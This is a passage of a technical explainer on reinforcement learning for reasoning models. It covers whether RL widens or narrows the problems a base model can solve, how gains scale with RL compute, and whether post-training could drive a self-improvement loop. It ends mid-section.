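Training on easy problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. The gains from hard problems are too small to mean much by themselves (0.2 points on MATH-500 is a single problem). Nguyen and colleagues found that continuing training to 2,048 steps lowered overall pass@k, but that pass@128 rose steadily on problems the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, and its overall score fell because the test consisted mostly of old ones. This would explain why *ProRL* found its gains on unfamiliar tasks.

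*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that under standard RLVR, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Some of these new successes may be chance. A base model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row almost half the time, and would have about an even chance of solving it in another 256 attempts.

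Nguyen and colleagues suggest that RLVR does poorly on hard problems because it changes the model so little that the model has to rely mostly on what it had already learned. They approximated several trained models by extending a straight line from the starting weights, then measured how far each real model's output probabilities differed from the approximation. The difference was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning.

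Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range deliberately. Since GRPO learns nothing when every answer in a group fails, they first gave the model a few solutions to problems beyond its reach. Each of three rounds had these steps:

1. Attempt every training problem 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. Choose between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and fine-tune it on a teacher model's solutions to them.
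3. Run GRPO on problems from a suitable range of difficulty.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three mathematics tests, the curriculum version of RLVR raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum version solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem. It also failed in about 38 cases that the starting models had solved, which left 350 failures in total. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers of gains and losses.

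The teacher's solutions may account for much of the improvement that the title attributes to curriculum reinforcement learning. The comparison includes no model that received the solutions without the reinforcement learning. The ordinary version, without a teacher, gives much the same result as the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight model distilled from R1-0528 got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 28.7% for an older distilled model less than a fifth of its size. The test setup may have cut off long answers or failed to recognise their format. If so, some of the gain came from learning to finish answers in the expected form. The counts of unsolved problems are doubtful too, since Cai and colleagues give 86 for one starting model whose pass@256 scores imply 53.

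### Gains and losses in the same models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that one training method could both add abilities and make existing ones likelier. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B, a chat model, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, then sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem. BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

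| Test | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
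| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

In mathematics, pass@1024 fell in five of the six comparisons. Cheng and colleagues point out that the AIME changes are weak evidence in either direction. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems that the trained model never solved. The base model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once.

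BoxNet provides much stronger evidence of expansion. After training, Gemma could still solve all 16 puzzles it had solved before, plus 14 new ones. On one of the new puzzles, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. The starting model's true success rate on that puzzle was almost certainly below 0.3%, so training multiplied it at least 240-fold. But that puzzle accounts for about three quarters of the correct answers on the 14 new ones, and Gemma solved most of the others only rarely. It also became less reliable on the old puzzles, which is why its pass@1 fell even though it could solve more puzzles.

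Losses can be just as large. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 238 to 228. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training, every program the model wrote for it was too slow. The same training raised pass@1024 on BoxNet to 67%, so the effect on one kind of task is a poor guide to the effect on another.

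Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by their main strategy, using 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

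Some of that 12.7% may be strategies that the base model already uses but that did not appear in its 16 answers, so the figure does not measure the share of newly invented strategies. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of base-model answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how many.

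They explain the gains and losses with a model in which an answer has two stages. The language model first picks a strategy from a fixed collection, then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to problems that look similar. In the simplest version, the trained model keeps only the favoured set of strategies, $S$, and chooses among them in the same proportions as before. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, the chance of picking a working one becomes

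$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base gives to a set of strategies. Suppose the base uses four strategies on some problem with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and only the last one works. If training favours the last two, the chance of success rises from 1% to 1/10, or 10%. If training favours the first two, it falls to zero. In both cases the base already had every strategy that the trained model uses.

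This account fits the results well. It predicts that pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the base solves about once in a thousand attempts, where a small change in preference decides whether any attempt succeeds. However, Cheng and colleagues assumed a fixed collection of strategies, so their model shows that pass@1024 can rise without new strategies but can't rule out that training adds some. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base already contains. Gemma's jump from 0 to 749 successes fits that claim only if a success rate too low to observe counts as an existing ability.

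### What the base has to contain

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems, so that they knew what the base models had seen. They controlled how many operations each problem needed and what it was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the final result were correct.

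In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so it only made existing abilities likelier. On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally but not reliably. Gains reached 42% and extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model almost always failed. Training problems that were too easy or too hard did not give these consistent gains.

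A second experiment varied the share of pretraining data that came from one of the settings. When that share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not transfer arithmetic skills to that setting. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations, although the base model had seen only the simplest two-operation problems there. Reinforcement learning had combined simple skills the base model already had into much longer solutions.

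Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on moderately hard problems, while the hardest ones benefited from a larger share of reinforcement learning. A company that adds mid-training between two releases may therefore be extending the range of problems the model can learn to solve through later reinforcement learning.

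These results reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of *ProRL*. Qwen's pretraining had covered ordinary mathematics and programming heavily, so reinforcement learning could add little at large $k$, while artificial puzzles left more room for improvement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast in mathematics. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but it raised only pass@1 when the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to large models, because 1% of a small arithmetic corpus is very different from 1% of the web, and a model with 100 million weights has far less knowledge to combine.

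### When the difference matters

For most users, making a rare success reliable is as good as adding a new ability. In the two-problem example, the base model takes an average of 50 attempts to solve A, and the trained model takes fewer than two. The base model's 2% success rate is almost useless without a way to recognise the right answer. R1-Zero's large one-attempt gain on AIME is a real improvement whether reinforcement learning added an ability or made an existing one likelier.

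The lost range matters to someone who has a reliable checker and a problem at the limit of what the model can do. They need only one correct proof or program in a thousand attempts, and the base model or an early checkpoint may find it when the fully trained model can't.

The distinction also matters for repeated rounds of training, because a limit set by the base model would eventually stop them from producing gains. Cai and colleagues give a small indication of how soon by counting how many of 1,948 training problems each of three Qwen models failed 256 times in a row.

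| Model | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

Two of the three models made nearly all their progress in the first round, even though a teacher supplied new solutions in every round. The third kept improving at a fairly steady rate. All three are small, and the largest base model in any of these experiments had 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as V3-Base, so the limit for a leading model could be much higher.

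## How gains grow with more reinforcement learning compute

A base model may have a limit, but developers mostly want to know how much further reinforcement learning (RL) can improve it and how much compute that will take. The earliest evidence came from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, which included two charts of AIME scores, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used for thinking. Both plots were close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. One line was much steeper than the other, and this difference is central to the debate about how long the gains can continue.

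### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's 2024 charts had no numbers on their compute axes, but it later released a version with relative values, which Ord used to compare the slopes for RL and thinking. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking compute for the same improvement, so matching a hundredfold increase in thinking takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

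Percentage points can mislead, because a score has less room to rise as it approaches 100%. Converting the scores to odds avoids this problem and gives the same rule. Each tenfold increase in RL compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and each tenfold increase in thinking quadrupled them.

The slope also held beyond o1. In OpenAI's chart from the o3 launch, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute across o1 and o3. The odds of a correct answer again roughly doubled with each tenfold increase. In percentage points, the score rose by about 15 per tenfold increase. One more increase at that rate would take it past 100%, so AIME scores can't be used to tell whether the trend continued.

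A comparison of o1 and o3 at different answer lengths gives the rule some further support. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as Ord's rule predicts. GPT-5 similarly needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord suggests that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, but he infers this from the rule, so the GPT-5 result isn't independent evidence for it.

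The evidence is broader for the thinking slope than for the RL slope. Ord found about the same benefit from longer thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an AIME-style exam and with several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, although gains level off earlier for some other combinations of model and test. The RL slope comes from one developer and one kind of exam, and it may include the effects of other changes. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the apparent benefit of RL came from longer thinking, and if o3 had a newer base model, some of its improvement came from pretraining.

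Ord attributes the shallow slope to how little information RL gives a model to learn from. In pretraining, every token of text provides feedback, but in RLVR an entire answer may only be marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that for tasks that take a model a million tokens or more, RL provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

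However, a bit of information about whether a solution worked may be far more useful than a bit about the next word on a web page. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million answers, so its correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose by 62 points. The information argument helps explain why learning from long tasks takes so much compute, but it doesn't predict how much a model will improve.

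### Why Epoch AI reported better returns

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) seems to contradict Ord. It argues that from around September 2024, new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

Ord's estimate is much lower. He combines his rule with two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, that a thousandfold increase in thinking improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training. RL compute would then have to rise a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the increase between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4. At that rate, tripling RL compute would match only about a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining.

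Much of the disagreement arises because the two estimates describe different changes. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. It says that with the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on a base model that cost only $20 million to pretrain. Post-training spending stays the same, so the saving comes from switching to a better method and, as with the tenfold compute-equivalent gain, from the longer answers that the method makes useful. A developer can make that switch only once. Ord's slope describes the effect of then adding more compute to the new method.

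Even with Ord's slope, RL was a bargain in 2024 because developers were spending so little on it. Suppose performance depends on

$$a \log P + b \log R$$

where $P$ is pretraining compute, $R$ is RL compute, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much each contributes. An extra unit of compute adds about $a/P$ if the developer spends it on pretraining and $b/R$ if it goes to RL. Ord's exchange rate makes $b$ a third of $a$. If RL is 1% of pretraining, the extra unit is still about 33 times as valuable in RL. The advantage disappears when RL reaches a third of pretraining, or 25% of the total. If tripling either one were equally useful, as Epoch AI suggests, the best share would be 50%. The two views therefore gave developers the same advice in 2024 and differ only about when to stop.

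An experiment with chess models supports a figure closer to 25%. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and used GRPO to train them on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. After trying 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted the results with

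$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt and $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the RL compute, measured against a fixed reference amount $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The first term depends on $L$, the model's prediction error after pretraining. The second is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain grows with the number of weights $N$ and especially with the number of pretraining tokens $T$. A better base model therefore scores higher at the same RL compute and improves faster as that compute increases.

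According to the fitted formula, the best share of compute for RL rises with the total compute budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. The match with Ord's 25% is partly luck, since chess puzzles are very different from AIME and the largest budget was about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain a leading model. Shen and colleagues found the same relationship between pretraining and RL in a language model with a billion weights that they trained on mathematics, but they did not estimate the best share for it. The chess result applies only to scores from a single attempt. More pretraining was often the better use of compute for raising the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

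### Curves with a ceiling

Straight lines can't continue forever on a test with a maximum score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, fits an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of problems a model solves after $C$ GPU-hours of RL. $R_0$ is the model's starting score, and $A$ is the score it would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$. $B$ sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

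Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with $B = 1$ and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute | Calculation | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 0.2 + 0.4/11 | 0.24 | |
| 10,000 | 0.2 + 0.4/2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 + 0.4/1.1 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 + 0.4/1.01 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The first three scores lie on a straight line. Anyone who extended it would predict 0.73 for a million GPU-hours, well above the ceiling.

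The researchers spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. They trained it on a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 for testing. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and tested it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as training R1-Zero took, though on newer and faster chips.

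In the short runs, several choices seemed to raise the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the generation and training software then computed more similar probabilities for each token. Replacing DAPO's objective with MiniMax's CISPO also raised it considerably. Other choices, including how the algorithm averages over tokens and whether it divides rewards by their standard deviation, mostly changed how quickly the model improved.

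Many of the differences in ceiling disappeared in the longer tests, in which the researchers started from the complete recipe and reversed one choice at a time. The ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, about the same as the variation between repeated runs of one recipe. Going back to DAPO's objective lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. One good choice can apparently make up for a missing one, so the large effects in the short runs can't simply be added together. The researchers kept the precision fix because it still helped on a larger model.

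Longer answers, larger batches and a larger base model had clearer effects on the ceiling.

| Run | Midpoint in GPU-hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-weight model | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger base model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches slow early progress. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 97% of its possible gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers has made 66%. A developer who compared the two in a short test could easily choose the standard run, even though it has the lower ceiling. The larger base model had the highest ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

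The 100,000-hour run used the larger batches, and its curve implies that it had already achieved about 98% of its possible gain, so another tenfold increase in compute would have added almost nothing. This ceiling applies to one base model, one set of problems and one recipe, and harder problems might have raised it. But it shows that gains from compute alone can run out while the score is still far below 100%. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) also finds that the effect of more RL compute depends on the combination of base model and training problems.

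### How far ahead the curves predict

The Meta team fitted its curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and results over the remaining 50,000 closely matched the prediction. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, instead predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

The team tested these predictions on problems similar to the ones in training. Cheng and colleagues used a wider range of tests for their Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both fits matched the early data almost perfectly and predicted later mathematics scores and overall averages well, but their predictions for programming and planning were much less reliable.

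The straight line was the better fit for the model trained only on mathematics, while the S-curve was better for the model trained on mathematics and code, whose gains levelled off. Cheng and colleagues derive both forms from their model of how RL changes which strategies a system tends to use. In that derivation, each form is only an approximation over a limited range, so a good fit to a short run is weak evidence of where the gains will end.

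These studies checked predictions over about a two- to threefold increase in compute. Ord's estimate of the RL compute needed to match a GPT generation extends OpenAI's curves by a factor of a million and depends on an uncertain exchange rate between thinking and pretraining. If ten times more RL compute were worth a pretraining increase of the square root of ten, instead of the cube root, matching a generation would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord's rule is a reasonable guide to the next tenfold increase, but the millionfold figure is little more than a guess.

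### What another tenfold increase costs

A tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute more when the model has already had more RL. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, three successive tenfold increases bring the total from 1.01 times pretraining compute to 1.1, 2 and then 11 times. The first increase adds 9% to the total, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Each further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by nearly ten.

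A developer that already has a base model can either continue RL on it or pretrain a better one. The table compares the extra compute each option needs, in multiples of the compute used for the original pretraining run. With the second option, the developer repeats the original amount of RL on the new base, which has to match the improvement from the tenfold increase in RL.

| RL compute, as a share of original pretraining | Continue RL on the old base | New base, at Ord's exchange rate | New base, if RL and pretraining scale equally well |
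|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 0.09 | 2.16 | 10.01 |
| 10% → 100% | 0.9 | 2.25 | 10.1 |
| 100% → 1,000% | 9 | 3.15 | 11 |

Keeping the old base takes much less compute than training a new one for the first increase, and still takes less for the second. For the third, on Ord's figures, a new base takes about a third of the compute that keeping the old one would. If extra RL worked as well as extra pretraining, keeping the old base would take slightly less compute even for the third increase.

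The table leaves out several factors. A larger base model also costs more to run, which favours continuing with the old one. More RL may require new problems and checkers, and Epoch AI warns that developers could run short of suitable problems. Experiments can also use more compute than the final run. Even with these factors included, the main reason the early gains took so little compute is that developers started with very little RL.

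### Did the rapid scale-up end on schedule?

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would catch up with that of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year", and its growth would then have to slow. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released about four months apart. That pace amounts to a thousandfold a year, while the compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold.

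Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described a similar path in January. He wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and then billions. At OpenAI's pace, spending would grow from $1 million to $100 million in about eight months and to $1 billion in a year.

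Josh You's starting point was partly wrong because he used Epoch AI's early estimate of the compute for R1's reasoning training, which was a little over two tenfold steps below the largest runs. DeepSeek's later disclosures imply about a hundredth of that estimate, which adds two more steps. If each step took three to five months, as You assumed, a developer at DeepSeek's level in May 2025 would have caught up with the largest runs between mid-2026 and early 2027. The correction matters less for the leading companies, though, because OpenAI was probably well ahead of DeepSeek in RL compute.

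In June 2025, Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that Ord reads as showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If the chart is accurate, xAI reached parity only two months after You's forecast. According to Transformer, however, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspected that xAI had weaker algorithms. This is consistent with the Meta team's finding that performance can level off at a limit specific to the training recipe.

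With GPT-5, released in August, OpenAI instead concentrated on post-training a smaller base model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less total training compute than its much larger predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably chose a smaller base because it lacked the time, data and experimental results to do as much post-training on a larger one. Large models also take longer to generate the answers that RL learns from. OpenAI has not published how much RL it used for GPT-5, so GPT-5 is not direct evidence of how close the company was to parity.

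By September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last at most about another year, moving its likely end from spring to autumn 2026. In November, Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to parity but had not quite reached it. He expected one or two more jumps from cheap RL.

The clearest report of RL using more compute than pretraining came in 2026, when Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that this was true of its Composer 1.5 model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model. The article concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at leading AI companies in general, but one specialised model is weak evidence for that. If the base was small, RL could exceed its pretraining compute without using an especially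 large amount.

You's prediction that RL would soon stop being a minor expense was therefore broadly right. It is harder to tell whether growth in RL compute then slowed, because there are too few public figures after o3 to measure a rate. Leading models kept improving quickly in 2026, so any slowdown did not stop overall progress. Better algorithms and new base models could have made up for it.

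Developers did return to new bases. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. If this is right, OpenAI kept the same base for much longer than the AI Futures Project thought when it suggested that the released o3 was built on GPT-4.1. Both accounts can be true if GPT-4.1 was a further-trained version of GPT-4o's base.

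However, "the same base" can't mean that the weights stayed unchanged across the whole series. GPT-5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, more than four months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.1 on newer text, at least through mid-training. That training could account for some of the gains that SemiAnalysis credits to post-training.

Later cutoffs suggest that OpenAI now alternates between the two options in the cost table. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 share a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so the improvement between them may have come from more RL on one base. GPT-5.5 has a cutoff of 1 December 2025 and costs twice as much per output token as GPT-5.4, which suggests but does not prove that it uses a new and larger base. New pretraining runs may still be fairly modest. In comments to Transformer, You said he did not expect a new run of $10^{27}$ operations, about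 a hundred times GPT-4's compute, until 2027. Such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs he estimates OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

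## What the record says about a self-improvement loop without pretraining

People planned nearly all the work behind the gains described so far. If AI systems could do that work, they could improve one another through repeated rounds of post-training on an existing base, without waiting for a new pretraining run. This loop would be one route to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more computing hardware. Several parts of the loop existed in 2024 and 2025, but AI systems did not yet do the research needed to sustain it.

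### How much retraining would slow an explosion

In March 2025 Tom Davidson analysed for Forethought how much the need to retrain would slow a software intelligence explosion. He used a standard growth model from economics, in which research improves software but further improvements get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also means more research, because the same hardware can do more of it. The returns parameter, $r$, determines which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $A$ is the level of software, its growth rate is proportional to

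$$A^{1-1/r}$$

Progress therefore accelerates if $r$ is above 1, stays steady at 1, and slows down below 1.

Davidson expresses his estimates as the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, which is $N = r/(r-1)$. His median for $N$ is about five, equivalent to an $r$ of 1.25, but he thinks $N$ could be as low as two or higher than ten.

Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, so doubling the pace requires halving the time for both steps. Five doublings of software still halve the research time. A sixth doubling lets developers train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves the training time, assuming that training time falls in proportion to compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios. For example, if one doubling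 would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI research becomes fully automated while training runs still take 100 days. In his case with $N = 3$, the AI labour available on the first day would double software in about 35 days.

Without retraining, each discovery makes the AI researchers more productive immediately. The first three doublings take about 76 days. The pace has then doubled, so the next three take 38 days, the three after that take 19, and so on. These periods add up to 152 days, or five months, which matches the spreadsheet. At that point software in the model becomes infinite, but in reality some other limit would stop it first.

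With retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continuously retraining the AI. Early discoveries have little effect because most of the AI's training used older methods. In Davidson's illustration, each training operation after 60 days is worth four of the original ones, but the total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. The explosion takes 16 months instead of five, partly because research gets only half the compute.

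| Doublings before the pace doubles | Equivalent $r$ | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

These delays are much longer than 20% because the spreadsheet starts with a long training run and very fast research. The simpler calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up.

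Davidson did not model post-training gains, which he says could avoid this delay. He thinks the version without retraining suits better prompting and tools, and "perhaps also fine-tuning". If he is right, the third column roughly shows how fast a loop without pretraining could go.

That would require post-training to take almost no time and to keep giving the same returns. R1-Zero's run took about eight days, far less than 100 days, but by the seventh doubling in the worked example, software is doubling about every eight days, so even a run that short would hold up progress. It is harder to tell whether the returns would last, and only the actual training runs provide evidence on that.

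### What the 2024 and 2025 models had

The table compares five documented steps with what a loop needs.

| Step | Who planned it | Main change | What AI output went into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | OpenAI staff, as far as is known | About ten times the training compute, and longer answers | Not disclosed |
| R1-Zero to R1 | DeepSeek staff | More training stages | R1-Zero's solutions, partly rewritten by V3 |
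| Mistral Medium 3 to Magistral Medium | Mistral staff | RL with longer answers | Difficulty ratings for the training problems |
| Plain GRPO to DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers | Five changes to the algorithm | The model's own attempts |
| MiniMax-M1's second stage | MiniMax staff | RL with longer answers | A filter for problems that had become too easy |

In these steps, AI systems wrote solutions, graded problems and judged answers, but people decided what to try and diagnosed what went wrong. DeepSeek and Mistral used one round's output as training data for the next, but a research loop would also need the improved model to devise a better training method.

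The source of each gain matters because hardware stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. A company can still give RL more compute by moving processors from pretraining or from serving customers. OpenAI's tenfold increase may have been possible this way, but another tenfold increase would take far more processors once RL already uses much of a company's compute.

Longer answers also help a self-improvement loop less than benchmark scores suggest. If an AI researcher writes 30 times as many tokens per task, the same hardware can run only about a thirtieth as many copies of it. In Davidson's model, software doubles when the whole AI workforce becomes twice as productive. An AI that scores higher by thinking longer meets that standard only if its better answers outweigh the lost copies. The problem would shrink if each answer took less compute.

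DAPO is a better example of software progress, because its gain over plain GRPO came from changes to the algorithm. Human researchers found those changes, but an AI that could reliably find similar improvements would speed up its own development without extra hardware.

### Solved problems as training data

Soon after OpenAI announced o3, commentators suggested that a reasoning model might be most valuable for training its successor. A model may need hundreds of attempts to solve a hard problem. Once a checker confirms a solution, the developer can discard the failures and train the next model on the success. That model finds such solutions more quickly and can use its compute on harder problems, whose solutions train the model after it. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in a similar way, by learning to choose the moves that a longer search had favoured.

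DeepSeek's work gives this argument some support, because a fresh copy of its base model trained on filtered solutions did slightly better than the model that wrote them. Without the filter, the new copy would also have learned from the earlier model's mistakes.

A fairly reliable checker may not be good enough. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 9% are right. The errors therefore do the most damage on hard problems, which a successor most needs to learn from. Outside mathematics and programming, checks are often much less reliable than this. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. Optimists reply that most useful tasks are easier to check than to solve,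 and that companies can build more realistic simulations for training.

The base model may also limit the loop. In many experiments with hundreds of attempts per problem, RL mainly made existing solutions more likely, and a model cannot pass on solutions it never finds. A limited loop could still help for a while. In the worked example, software becomes ten times better in about 81 days, by which time progress is 2.2 times as fast. If post-training then produced no further gains, the company would need a new base model, but it would have much better AI researchers to start building it. The factor of ten is only illustrative, since a tenfold compute-equivalent gain on a mathematics test need not make AI researchers ten times as productive.

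The third objection is that research depends on judgement, such as knowing which experiments are worth running. Feedback on that choice may take weeks and a lot of compute, so a model gets little practice at it. R1-Zero's weak results on software repair also suggest that skills learned on short problems may not transfer well to long projects. But AI companies may not need much transfer, because much of AI research is programming, and a model that is very good at programming could help researchers overcome the remaining weaknesses.

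### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tested whether a model can keep learning without any problems written by people. One model both sets the tasks and solves them, while an ordinary Python interpreter checks the results:

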